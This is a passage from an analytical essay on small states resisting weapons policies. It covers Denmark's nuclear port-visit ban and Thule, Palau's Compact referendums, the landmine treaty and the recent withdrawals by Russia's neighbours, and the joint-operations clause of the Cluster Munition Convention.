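The allies complained, but there is little sign that they withdrew any protection. Under a NATO plan that Denmark accepted in 1982, about seven squadrons of aircraft and a British brigade would come to its aid in a crisis. The plan promised Denmark less than it promised Norway, probably in part because Danish Social Democrats did not want the Americans to store heavy equipment in the country. In 1987 Britain considered disbanding the brigade or sending it to Germany, but it did so to save money. Danish voters could oppose the missiles and still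 support NATO. Support for membership peaked at 69 per cent in the summer of 1983, at the height of the argument over the missiles.

### A letter to the captain

The footnotes did not affect any ships. The opposition took up port visits in the spring of 1988, after several former American officials said that US warships kept their nuclear weapons aboard when visiting foreign ports. Paul Warnke, a former assistant secretary of defense, told a Danish reporter that Denmark's government knew this very well and had accepted it. He asked whether a ship was supposed to leave its weapons on a barge, according to Kristensen's *Nuclear Post Visits to Denmark During the Cold War*. A Danish official admitted as much, saying "we closed one eye," in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Uneasy Over Danish Bid to Bolster Ban on Visiting A-Armed Ships*.

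On 14 April the Danish parliament passed a Social Democratic resolution urging the government to inform visiting ships of the nuclear ban, which covered ports. Captains did not have to reply. The government had offered to remind only foreign governments, so the parties were arguing about whom to notify. Sauerberg (1988), in *The General Election in Denmark 1988*, thought this difference too marginal to explain the election that followed.

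The letter mattered to Washington because of its policy of neither confirming nor denying that American ships carried nuclear weapons. American officials had never acknowledged the Danish ban, since doing so would have implied that every visiting ship carried none, while Danish ministers kept assuring voters that the allies knew of the ban and respected it. Kristensen (2004), in *The 1988 National Election*, concludes from declassified American cables that the two policies had coexisted without affecting each other. The letter would have made that harder by reminding every captain of the ban in writing, even though it required no answer.

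Danish ministers helped arrange the warnings that followed. On 15 April George Shultz expressed deep concern "at the request of the Danish government". He objected only to carrying out the resolution in a way inconsistent with American policy, a condition that officials in both capitals soon forgot. Washington urged Britain and other allies to speak up too, so that the objections would not look purely American. The West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote a letter of concern that his officials planned to give to the press. Lord Carrington, NATO's secretary general, said that the reminder would run counter to "the principles of shared burdens and benefits". Yet the Danish newspaper Berlingske Tidende quoted unnamed NATO sources who thought the alliance could live with the resolution.

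### The election of May 1988

Schlüter told parliament that he feared for the agreements under which allies would reinforce Denmark, and promised to report back within ten days. Five days later he called an election for 10 May. Sauerberg gives several domestic reasons for Schlüter's haste. The vote on ships was the government's 23rd formal defeat on defence. Schlüter could also embarrass the new Social Democratic leader, Svend Auken, by accusing him of breaking a promise to back the compromise. Small parties would have no time to collect the roughly 20,000 signatures they needed to run. NATO was also a promising election issue, since 59 per cent of Danes supported membership that March and 16 per cent opposed it.

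Auken accused the United States and Britain of meddling. The American ambassador, Terence Todman, denied it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Participation in NATO Key Issue in Danish Election*, but he was also sending Shultz telegrams about how well the foreign pressure was working on Danish voters. A White House spokesman remarked that "To me 'Danish' is breakfast", and an official apology followed the same night.

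The results do not support Todman's account. Schlüter's Conservatives fell 1.5 points to 19.3 per cent, and the Social Democrats gained slightly. The Progress Party, a protest party that campaigned little on NATO, gained the most, rising from 4.8 to 9.0 per cent. Only 11 per cent of voters named NATO as important to their choice. That is a lot for foreign policy, which normally matters most to 2 or 3 per cent of Danish voters, but it is hard to conclude from these results that fear changed the country's mind.

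The warnings probably had more effect on the parties. After three weeks of negotiations, the Radical Liberals joined Schlüter's government on 3 June and agreed to stop forming majorities with the left, which ended the footnotes. But the allies may only have hastened this change, because the Radical Liberals had signalled before the election that they wanted to leave the alternative majority.

On 7 June the foreign minister, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, sent every diplomatic mission in Copenhagen a note repeating that Denmark did not accept nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime, "including Danish ports". The note also expressed respect for the policy of neither confirming nor denying. Deseret News' *Denmark Says NATO Ships With N-Weapons Can Dock* reported that individual ships would receive no such notice. The permit for each visit would contain a new sentence that did not use the word "nuclear".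 The United States replied that it noted the minister's respect for American policy, and did not mention the ban. A British defence minister told Parliament that Royal Navy visits would continue "under the same procedures" as before, according to Hansard (1988), the parliamentary record.

The first American warship to call after the election was USS Conyngham, a sister ship of the USS Buchanan. Kristensen's *USS Conyngham Visit to Aalborg, Denmark, July 1988* documents that it could fire rockets with nuclear warheads and that its crew had passed an inspection in handling them that April. Greenpeace boats and swimmers kept it from docking for more than eight hours. It is not known whether the ship was carrying nuclear warheads. The New Zealand cabinet had refused the Buchanan because it could not be certain that ship carried none, but the Danish government said it had no reason to doubt its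 ally.

### The secret permission for Thule

Danish governments had been ignoring the possible presence of nuclear weapons for much longer in Greenland, where the United States ran an air base at Thule under a 1951 agreement. In November 1957 the American ambassador asked Hansen whether he wanted to be told before nuclear weapons arrived there. Five days later Hansen gave him a written statement, which he described as informal, personal and highly secret, with one copy for each side. In it he wrote that he saw no need to comment, since the Americans had submitted no concrete plan and had not asked for Denmark's view. The U.S. State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks* shows that Washington took this as permission because Hansen had neither objected nor asked to be told. The next month he told NATO that Denmark did not want nuclear weapons on its soil.

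Four nuclear bombs arrived at Thule in February 1958 and stayed for most of the year. From December 1959 until the summer of 1965 the base held 48 nuclear warheads for air defence missiles. The Americans also kept bombers in the air in case of a Soviet surprise attack, and these crossed Greenland with nuclear weapons, usually at least twice a day, according to Kristensen's *Secrecy On A Sliding Scale*. The Danish government knew that B-52s often flew over, but the Americans did not tell it what the planes carried.

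On 21 January 1968, less than 48 hours before a Danish election, one of these bombers crashed on the sea ice near Thule with four thermonuclear bombs. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered radioactive debris. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crash quotes the Danish foreign minister, who announced the next day that there were no nuclear weapons in Greenland and that the ban covered its airspace. American officials understood the policy differently and reminded the Danish ambassador of Hansen's statement. After four months of negotiations, the United States agreed not to store nuclear weapons in Greenland, or fly them over it, without Danish consent. The new agreement did not cover port visits.

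The Danish public learned of Hansen's statement in 1995. A government report blamed him for giving a tacit go-ahead and accepted that the Americans had acted in good faith. The foreign minister then assured reporters that no nuclear weapons had ever been on the ground in Greenland, and a few days later received an American letter listing the ones that had been there. An official inquiry concluded in 1997 that Danish governments in the 1960s had publicly banned nuclear weapons in Greenland while secretly accepting them. A remark by Denmark's chief of defence supports a kinder reading. In February 1968 he told the American embassy that officials had always taken the ban on storage to apply only to the European part of the country, although ministers had told the public the opposite a month earlier.

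The exception at Thule makes Denmark's refusal look less impressive and the mild American response less surprising. Washington tolerated the ban for thirty years partly because its bombers and ships operated much as before. Denmark is therefore weak evidence that an ally will tolerate a refusal that hinders its operations. The 1968 agreement was a real restriction, but it came about only because of a plane crash. Since Hansen's statement stayed secret for 38 years, other refusals that look firm today may also have private exceptions.

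### Palau's constitution and the Compact

Palau had about 14,000 people in the late 1980s. The United States had administered the islands since 1947 under a United Nations trusteeship, which obliged it to prepare them for self-government. Palau was negotiating an end to the trusteeship while still depending on the United States for money, defence and its legal status.

Palau's constitution bans the use, testing, storage and disposal of nuclear weapons in the country unless approved by three-quarters of the votes cast in a referendum on that specific question. The text appears in International IDEA's *Issues in relation to which referendums are mandatory at the national level*. Under a separate clause, agreements with other countries normally need two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a simple majority in a referendum, but an agreement that authorises any of these nuclear activities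 needs three-quarters of the referendum vote.

Under the Compact of Free Association, Palau would govern itself, while the United States took full responsibility for its defence for 50 years. American forces could choose sites on land and operate nuclear-capable or nuclear-powered ships and aircraft without saying what they carried. In return, Palau would get an estimated $478 million over 15 years, according to *U.S. Trust Territory* (1989), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. That was about $34,000 per resident, and $148 million of the total would come in the first year. American funds already supplied more than half of the government's revenue.

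Neither nuclear clause mentions ships passing through, so people could dispute whether the clauses covered them. In September 1986 Palau's highest court held that three sections of the Compact conflicted with the nuclear clauses, according to a letter from the plaintiffs' lawyer that the United Nations (1986) circulated, so the Compact needed 75 per cent of the vote.

### Ten votes in ten years

Palauans voted on the Compact eight times and on lowering the threshold twice.

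| Date | Question | In favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1983 | Compact | 62.1% | Short of 75% |
| September 1984 | Compact | 67.1% | Short of 75% |
| February 1986 | Compact | 72.2% | Short of 75% |
| December 1986 | Compact | 66.0% | Short of 75% |
| June 1987 | Compact | 67.6% | Short of 75% |
| 4 August 1987 | Lower the threshold | 73.3% | Annulled in court |
| 21 August 1987 | Compact | 73.0% | Short of 75% |
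| February 1990 | Compact | 60.8% | Short of 75% |
| November 1992 | Lower the threshold | 62.4% | Passed |
| November 1993 | Compact | 68.4% | Passed |

In 1983 voters also answered a separate question on an agreement about radioactive, chemical and biological materials, and only 52.9 per cent approved it. Some people evidently wanted the Compact but not its nuclear terms. GAO found that others opposed the Compact because they thought the money inadequate or worried about American rights to use their land. Yutaka Gibbons, a high chief after whom the 1986 case is named, feared that Palau would share the fate of Bikini Atoll, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs.

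The pressure was worst in 1987. In July President Lazarus Salii furloughed about two-thirds of the government's executive workforce for three months because there was no money to pay them. The amendment and the sixth vote on the Compact followed in August. The Compact got 5,964 votes, 160 fewer than it needed without the amendment. By then Palau's government was treating the amendment as valid, which would have made a simple majority enough, and in November President Reagan certified to Congress that Palau had approved the Compact.

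A group of women had gone to court over the amendment in August. In early September somebody fired shots at the home of the speaker of Palau's lower house, and a firebomb exploded. The father of an opponent of the Compact was murdered. These attacks came shortly before a court hearing on the approval process, according to GAO's *Trust Territory Supplement* (1989). The women withdrew their suit, and GAO judged that violence and pressure from the Compact's supporters were significant factors in the withdrawal. American officials did not investigate, because they did not want to interfere in local politics. The women refiled in March 1988. The next month a judge declared the amendment "null, void, and of no effect", according to Peace Magazine's *Disarmament Campaigns*. Palau's Supreme Court ruled in August 1988 that Palau had not ratified the Compact.

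Salii killed himself that month. His successor, Ngiratkel Etpison, campaigned hard for the Compact in 1990, but it got its lowest share in any of the referendums. Observers from Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights organisation, found the voting orderly, but every voter they spoke to felt under great pressure. In 1992 Palau voted on the amendment again. It won 62.4 per cent, enough to change the constitution but far less than the Compact had needed for approval. A year later the Compact passed with a smaller share than it had won in two of its defeats. It took effect in 1994 (Gootnick 2012, *Compact of Free Association*).

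### Two kinds of pressure

Denmark's allies hinted vaguely that they might withdraw something Danes already had, and the hint depended on Danish ministers to make it sound credible at home. It worked because Schlüter had his own reasons for wanting an election and the Radical Liberals were ready to change sides. A government that believed in the resolution could probably have written the same note in June without an election, since the Americans had objected to only one way of carrying it out.

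Washington could press Palau to approve the Compact without making threats, by withholding the aid that came with it. Congress set aside Compact money in fiscal year 1986 on condition that Palau approve the agreement, and the money went unspent. The Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia, which came out of the same trust territory, have received Compact aid since 1986, eight years longer than Palau. Palau still received trusteeship grants in the meantime, so it did not lose the full difference. The Palauan government was also partly responsible for its cash crisis. It had signed a $32.5 million power station contract, without competitive bidding, with a firm that made questionable payments to Palauan officials.

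The money probably didn't convert many voters, since support for the Compact moved between 61 and 73 per cent with no steady trend. The long delay kept the question open until Palau changed the rule. Palau's leaders kept going back to the voters because the alternative was to remain a trust territory.

### What each got for resisting

The best case for Denmark is that it restated its ban and suffered almost no penalty. Before the election, ministers had opposed giving visiting ships any written reminder. Afterwards the foreign minister wrote to every nuclear power that the ban applied, including in ports, and the Americans declared the matter closed. Kristensen argues that disputes over ship visits in New Zealand, Denmark, Japan and elsewhere had persuaded some senior officials in the first Bush administration that the visits caused too much political trouble. Bush's 1991 decision to take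 tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships finally made Danish practice match policy, though Kristensen gives Danish governments no credit for it.

The Danish footnotes stopped Denmark's payments for the missiles but not their deployment. They later had a poor reputation in Denmark. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, prime minister from 2001, repeatedly cited them as an example of disloyalty to the United States, and in 2003 he took Denmark into the invasion of Iraq, which most NATO members stayed out of.

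Palau got some extra money for holding out. In a side agreement of May 1989, the United States promised $800,000 for the prison and up to $400,000 a year for five years to fight narcotics, a total of at most $2.8 million, or about 0.6 per cent of the main package. The long dispute also gave a committee of the US House of Representatives time to press for more funds and an independent prosecutor and auditor. The main package rose from more than $430 million in an early version of the Compact in 1982 to $478 million, but inflation accounts for at least part of the increase. American aid continued after the first 15 years, and GAO's *Compact of Free Association* (2011) reports a projection of $427 million for 2011 to 2024.

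Palau also kept the ban itself. The amendment lowered the threshold only for the Compact, and the constitution as revised in 1992 still requires three-quarters of the vote for any other agreement to bring in nuclear weapons, according to Constitute's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)*. Because of Bush's decision, the United States had much less use for Palau's waiver when the Compact took effect than it would have had in 1983.

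## The landmine ban and the states now leaving it

New Zealand, Denmark and Palau tried to keep a weapon off their own territory, but in the 1990s a group of mostly small states tried to get rid of anti-personnel mines everywhere. These mines explode when somebody steps on them or comes near them, sometimes decades after soldiers laid them. The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention after the city where governments signed it, bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer but leaves anti-tank mines legal. Delegates finished the treaty in Oslo in September 1997. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them and stayed out.

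### Why the talks left Geneva

Governments had been discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 United Nations agreement. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In May 1996 a long review in Geneva ended with new rules, including one that mines must be detectable, but no ban. The states that used mines most would not agree to one, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts.

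That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. He closed the meeting by inviting them back in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, which few of them had expected. From then on the governments that wanted a ban negotiated mainly with one another and with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of charities, and no longer had to argue about whether mines should be legal. The rules for the final talks also allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. With about ninety governments taking part, it took about thirty to block a clause, whereas in Geneva a single state could do so.

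Canada is a member of the G7 and is small only compared with the United States. It set the deadline and supplied much of the publicity, but smaller states did a lot of the work. Belgium was the first country to ban antipersonnel mines by national law, in March 1995, and in June 1997 it hosted a conference at which 97 governments promised to finish a treaty that year. Austrian diplomats drafted the text and revised it in response to comments. Norway hosted the final negotiations and, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2019), later co-chaired several of the committees that ran the treaty. This work took competent officials, some money and a willingness to annoy the United States, but no military power.

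A treaty made this way binds only the countries that choose to join. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out, and American officials could fairly say that most of the world's mines belonged to countries outside the treaty. The campaigners chose a clear ban over a weak agreement that everyone would join, betting that only a clear ban would shame countries, including those that stayed out.

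### What the Americans wanted in Oslo

The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and in 1994 President Clinton called for their eventual elimination. But in January 1997 his administration chose to pursue a ban in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus, and talks there never got going. It announced only on 18 August, two weeks before the Oslo negotiations opened, that it would attend them.

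The American delegation brought a package of demands. It wanted to keep using mines in Korea, where they would slow a North Korean attack on Seoul, a short drive from the border. It also wanted to keep its mixed anti-tank systems, which scatter anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together so that enemy soldiers cannot easily clear the anti-tank mines by hand. The anti-personnel mines in these systems destroy themselves within hours or days. The United States asked the conference to define them as devices protecting the anti-tank mines, which would have exempted them from the ban. It also asked for a delay of up to nine years for some obligations, and the right to withdraw, even during a war, if its supreme national interests were at stake.

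Each request had a military reason, and the Korean one was serious. The other delegations refused mainly because of the consequences of granting them. Many other governments could also have cited a dangerous border. If an anti-personnel mine became legal when packed with an anti-tank mine, other producers could repackage theirs. A right to leave in wartime would have released members just when the ban was supposed to protect people. The treaty instead requires a member to give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over.

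The chairman, the South African diplomat Jacob Selebi, gave the Americans an extra day while Clinton telephoned other leaders. Clinton narrowed the demands but would not give up the mixed systems. On 17 September he announced that the United States would not sign, saying there was "a line that I simply cannot cross". Delegates adopted the text the next day, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa in December.

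Even if the small states had granted the exceptions, the United States might well have stayed out of the treaty. Joining would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, which in 1999 rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests.

### Allies who signed

Fourteen of NATO's sixteen members signed the landmine ban in 1997, all but the United States and Turkey. That was too many allies for Washington to punish, and it did not publicly cite the treaty as a reason to cancel an exercise, refuse an arms sale or weaken a defence promise. Clinton had also endorsed the goal of a ban, so it would have been odd to treat allies as disloyal for reaching it first.

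The allies helped keep the practical consequences small. The treaty requires each member to destroy the mines under its "jurisdiction or control" within four years, and the United States stored anti-personnel mines in several of the countries that signed. Norway decided that the American mines there had to go, and the United States removed them in 2002, before the Norwegian deadline. Italy and Spain also had American stocks removed. Germany, Japan and Britain (whose Indian Ocean territory of Diego Garcia hosts an American base) held that American mines were not under their jurisdiction or control, and left them where they were. As with Denmark's arrangement over ships, the ban then applied to everyone except the ally most likely to break it. Norway's case shows that a NATO member could take the stricter view without suffering for it.

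Joint operations raised a harder question, because members also promise never to "assist" anyone in doing what the treaty bans. A Canadian officer planning a campaign with Americans who might lay mines could be breaking the law. Canada declared when it ratified the treaty that merely taking part in an operation with a state outside it would not count as assistance. Britain wrote a similar protection for its soldiers into its 1998 law. The problem stayed mostly theoretical, since the Americans laid almost no mines.

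### How a weapon becomes shameful

Before the 1990s the anti-personnel mine carried little stigma, and most armies regarded it as ordinary equipment. Campaigners shifted attention from soldiers to farmers and children who had lost legs. The treaty then set a simple rule, with no exceptions for type or place, so any new use was a scandal. The Norwegian Nobel Committee added to the stigma by awarding the 1997 Peace Prize to the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, some weeks before the signing. Stigma also has less noticed material effects. Factories close, officers stop training with the weapon, and a government that wants it back may find nobody to buy from.

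By late 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift. The number of states with mine-contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The treaty has kept the legal export trade closed, but exports had already fallen to almost nothing before Oslo, partly because of the American moratorium of 1992. More than fifty countries once made the mines. The current version of *Understanding Landmines* (2020), from FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, lists 12 that still develop, produce or acquire them, only four of them actively.

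The casualty figures are weaker evidence for the ban's effect than campaigners suggest. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine signals possible withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty* credits the ban with cutting yearly casualties by more than 75 per cent since the late 1990s. The baseline is probably the estimate of about 26,000 victims a year that circulated at the time. The ICBL's own annual survey, Landmine Monitor, recorded only around 9,000 in 1999, when its coverage was thinner than it is now. It counted 6,929 for 2025, the most since 2020. About half were in two countries that never joined the treaty, with 1,891 in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, according to Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Elsewhere, some of the improvement came from wars ending and from mine clearance, for which the United States has been the largest donor.

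The behaviour of states outside the treaty is a better test, and the results are mixed. According to Global Rift, even the major holdouts largely avoided using the weapon for years. That overstates the restraint of Russia, which mined Chechnya heavily from 1999, and of India and Pakistan, which mined their border in 2001 and 2002, but it is much more accurate for the United States.

| Date | President | American policy |
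|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | Clinton | Stop using the mines outside Korea by 2003, mixed systems excepted; join by 2006 if alternatives are ready |
| 2004 | G. W. Bush | Drop the aim of joining; give up long-lasting mines after 2010 but keep self-destructing ones |
| 2014 | Obama | Stop producing and acquiring the mines; no use outside the Korean Peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Commanders may use self-destructing mines anywhere |
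| 2022 | Biden | Return to Obama's limits |
| 2024 | Biden | Make an exception to supply Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Lift the geographic limits again |

US landmine policy has changed with the party in the White House, but practice has hardly changed. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the United States used antipersonnel mines only once after 1997, in Afghanistan in 2002, and made no new ones. Bush's policy and Trump's first-term policy both allowed more than the armed forces did. Stigma seems to have restrained them, though mines may simply have been of little use against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan.

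The American transfers to Ukraine in 2024 were the more serious breach, because Ukraine belongs to the treaty and accepted mines from its protector that it had promised never to acquire or use. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, rescinded Biden's 2022 policy in a memo. Commanders may again decide where and when to use self-destructing mines, in Korea or anywhere else.

### Five neighbours of Russia leave

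By then the treaty was losing members for the first time. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it. They said that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" and that their armies needed flexibility and freedom of choice (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland followed in April. On 8 May the Lithuanian parliament, which had already taken the country out of the treaty on cluster munitions, voted unanimously to leave the landmine treaty (Norwegian People's Aid, 2025). The three Baltic exits took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

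Russia's conduct in Ukraine was the main reason states decided to leave the treaty. Russia never joined it and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine, which the Ukrainian foreign ministry complains gives the aggressor an "asymmetric advantage". Dense Russian minefields also helped stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, and many European officers took this as proof that mines still work for an army defending a prepared line. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, who oversees Finland's military engineers, says one reason for leaving was what the Finns learned about mines from Ukrainians.

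FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a Swedish defence research report, uses Finland as a case study. It puts most weight on changed Finnish judgements of Russian strategy and tactics, but also lists political shifts in the United States and Finland, and Finland's demographic and economic circumstances. Liang notes that the ministers' announcement came after Washington suggested it might attach conditions to its promise to defend NATO members. If frontline states doubted that help would come quickly, or at all, a cheap weapon that lets a few soldiers delay many would look more attractive.

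Ukraine also wanted to leave, but a country at war cannot, so in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The other members rejected this in December, affirming that the treaty does not allow suspension. In the final report of their meeting, they only expressed "regret" about the five legal withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this was too weak.

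### The case against leaving

Campaigners have argued that the departing states are bringing back a danger to their own people. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) notes that Finnish and Polish authorities still get requests to clear mines and shells from the Second World War, and it calls the parliamentary approvals of the withdrawals formal but rushed. Lech Wałęsa, Poland's former president, was among 101 Nobel laureates who warned against the withdrawals, and African members of the treaty, led by South Africa, asked the five to reconsider. MAG, a British mine-clearing charity, acknowledged that the fear of Russia was legitimate but asked the five to keep observing the ban after leaving, find other means of defence and rejoin later.

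Mikkonen responds that Finland will record where its mines are and remove them after a war. That may be realistic for minefields a professional army lays in advance along its own border, which are the kind that defenders of the exits tend to describe. It is much less realistic for mines laid in a hurry during a retreat or scattered by rockets and drones. Campaigners often dismiss the mine's military value altogether, which is hard to defend after the experience of 2023. They don't need that claim, because they can accept that mines work and still think they harm civilians too much.

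Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty. Foreign minister Espen Barth Eide said it was important to keep a global stigma against a weapon that goes on maiming people long after a war, as Fouche reported for Reuters in April 2025. Norway also published a statement regretting Finland's plan to leave. Its choice was easier than Finland's, because its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is more than 1,300. The Norwegian government was also confident in its modern defences, according to *Norway does not plan to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

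### Buying the mines back

Finland plans to start with a million mines, the same number it finished destroying in 2015. The budget is about 100 million euros and production should begin in 2028, according to *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) in the Finnish political magazine *Demokraatti*. Mine clearers destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines worldwide in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Finland says it will lay no live mines in peacetime.

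Finland has to make its own landmines because there are few foreign sellers. Most of its partners still belong to the treaty and may not produce them, which leaves suppliers such as the United States, South Korea and Israel. The ban therefore still makes it harder for Finland to get mines, nearly thirty years after Oslo and even though Finland has left the treaty. The delay should not be exaggerated, though, because about half a dozen Finnish firms could make the mines. Mikkonen thinks Poland and the Baltic states might also be interested in them.

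Poland is moving on a larger scale. It wants to produce both anti-personnel and anti-tank mines at home, and in July 2026 its army was sounding out firms about deliveries of millions of mines, according to Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* (2026). Prime Minister Donald Tusk said on the eve of Poland's exit from the convention that the country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours if a threat emerged, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026). BNS's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reported that Lithuania's deputy defence minister spoke of ordering tens of thousands of anti-personnel mines. These are plans to stockpile mines and prepare to use them, and none of the three governments has announced that it is laying any.

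The exits have also created a problem inside NATO, the reverse of the one in 1997. FOI expects particular trouble between Finland and Sweden because their armed forces work closely together and Sweden interprets the treaty strictly. Swedish soldiers fighting in Finland may now have to keep clear of Finnish minefields, a worry Canadians once had about American ones.

### Does stigma depend on feeling safe?

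The most obvious explanation for the withdrawals is that small European states rejected landmines while they felt secure and reconsidered when they no longer did. The dates when they joined the treaty support this. The Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered NATO. Finland, which had relied on mines to defend a long border without allies, did not join until 2012, and Poland signed in 1997 but took fifteen years to ratify.

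Lebanon is the best evidence that a state in danger can still support the ban. It joined in 2026 in the middle of a war, and Norwegian People's Aid's *Lebanon joins the Mine Ban Treaty amid war and invasion* presents this as proof that the norm is still strong. After the five withdrawals, Lebanon's accession brought the membership to 162. But Lebanon differs from Finland in more than the level of danger. Mines have been killing Lebanese civilians for decades, and its government was not counting on them to stop an invasion. A threatened government wants mines only if it believes they would help against the enemy it fears, and the war in Ukraine persuaded Russia's neighbours that they would.

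The United States also fits the simple theory badly. It has loosened its rules three times since 1997, once under Bush and twice under Trump, though its own territory faced no comparable threat. American policy seems to have depended more on who was president and how much that president cared about foreign opinion.

The stigma against landmines also persists in the states that left the ban. They gave notice, waited six months and promised to go on protecting civilians, and Poland assured the United Nations (2025) that its values "remain unchanged". A government that regarded mines as ordinary equipment would not have bothered to say so. But this restraint is easy in peacetime, and nobody knows how much of it would survive a Russian attack.

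The alliance may have mattered as much as the mood. A NATO member that gave up mines had to rely more on American reinforcements, so the United States was in effect supporting a ban it refused to sign. That would explain why the return of mines roughly coincided with doubts about the American guarantee. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has urged the states that left to rejoin quickly. According to Mikkonen, the Finnish army can store such mines for more than fifty years.

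## The cluster munition ban and its clause for joint operations

Canada and Britain had relied on a declaration and a national law to protect their soldiers from the landmine treaty's ban on assistance. When governments negotiated a ban on cluster munitions ten years later, several American allies wanted that protection in the new treaty itself. They got it in Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and members have disagreed ever since about how much the article allows.

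### Bomblets that do not explode

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) explains that many bomblets fail to explode on landing and can kill people for years afterwards. One common American artillery shell, the M864, carries 72 bomblets, so a hundred shells scatter 7,200. The US Defense Department gives a failure rate below 2.35 per cent, which would leave up to about 170 live bomblets, but it has classified the test data. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) cites historical rates of 6 to 14 per cent, which would leave roughly 430 to 1,000.

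The campaign for a ban gained force in 2006, when Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the last days of a war with Hezbollah, and villagers returned to find many unexploded bomblets in their fields. The Geneva forum that had failed to ban landmines also would not negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, where 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

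Peru hosted the next conference, and Austria hosted the one after that in December 2007. According to Military Wiki's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 79 countries adopted a declaration of principles at the conference New Zealand hosted in Wellington in February 2008. Ireland hosted and chaired the final negotiations in Dublin that May. A New Zealand diplomat led the talks there on which weapons to ban, and an Austrian led the talks on helping victims.

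Britain wanted to keep a helicopter rocket that carried only nine bomblets. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Excuses* (2008), written during the talks, pointed out that one Apache helicopter could fire 684 of them in a volley. The final text exempts a weapon only if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Britain gave up its rockets before the conference ended. Supporters of a strict ban thus largely prevailed on which weapons to prohibit, but they gave way on joint operations.

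On 30 May, 107 countries adopted the treaty, including 7 of the 14 that had used cluster munitions. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out.

### American pressure on the talks

The United States attended none of the conferences, even as an observer, but it lobbied governments that did. During the Dublin talks, Stephen Mull, a State Department official, told reporters that the draft could keep American warships from joining allies in disaster relief, because most of the ships carried cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for the ban, wrote from Dublin that Washington was pushing Britain hard to insert a "massive loophole" for joint operations.

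WikiLeaks later published 428 American diplomatic cables about cluster munitions, sent from 100 places between 2003 and 2010. Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* (2020) describes American attempts, recorded in the cables, to influence allies and other states, especially over interoperability. After negotiators finished the treaty, American diplomats also tried to influence how members interpreted it and wrote it into national law.

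Washington's allies had their own reasons for wanting a clause like Article 21, so the cables do not prove that Washington was responsible for it. British, Canadian and Australian troops were fighting alongside Americans in Afghanistan, where American forces had used cluster munitions in 2001 and 2002. An allied officer who helped plan a similar strike after their country joined the treaty might have faced prosecution at home.

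### Article 21, paragraph by paragraph

Under Article 1 of the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), members promise never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. Article 21 deals with countries that have not joined.

Paragraph 1 requires members to encourage other countries to join. Under paragraph 2, a member must tell the non-members it cooperates with militarily about its obligations, promote the treaty's norms and make "its best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The landmine treaty imposes no such duty.

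The concession is in paragraph 3, which allows a member's forces and citizens, "notwithstanding" Article 1, to take part in military cooperation and operations with non-members that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party".

Under paragraph 4, a member still may not develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, and may not "itself" stockpile, transfer or use them. It also may not expressly request their use "in cases where the choice of munitions used is within its exclusive control".

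The dispute is about assistance, which paragraph 4 of Article 21 does not mention. Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan have supported the view that Article 21 can override the ban on assisting. The wording gives them a good argument, because paragraph 4 would not need to repeat parts of Article 1 if that article still applied in full to joint operations.

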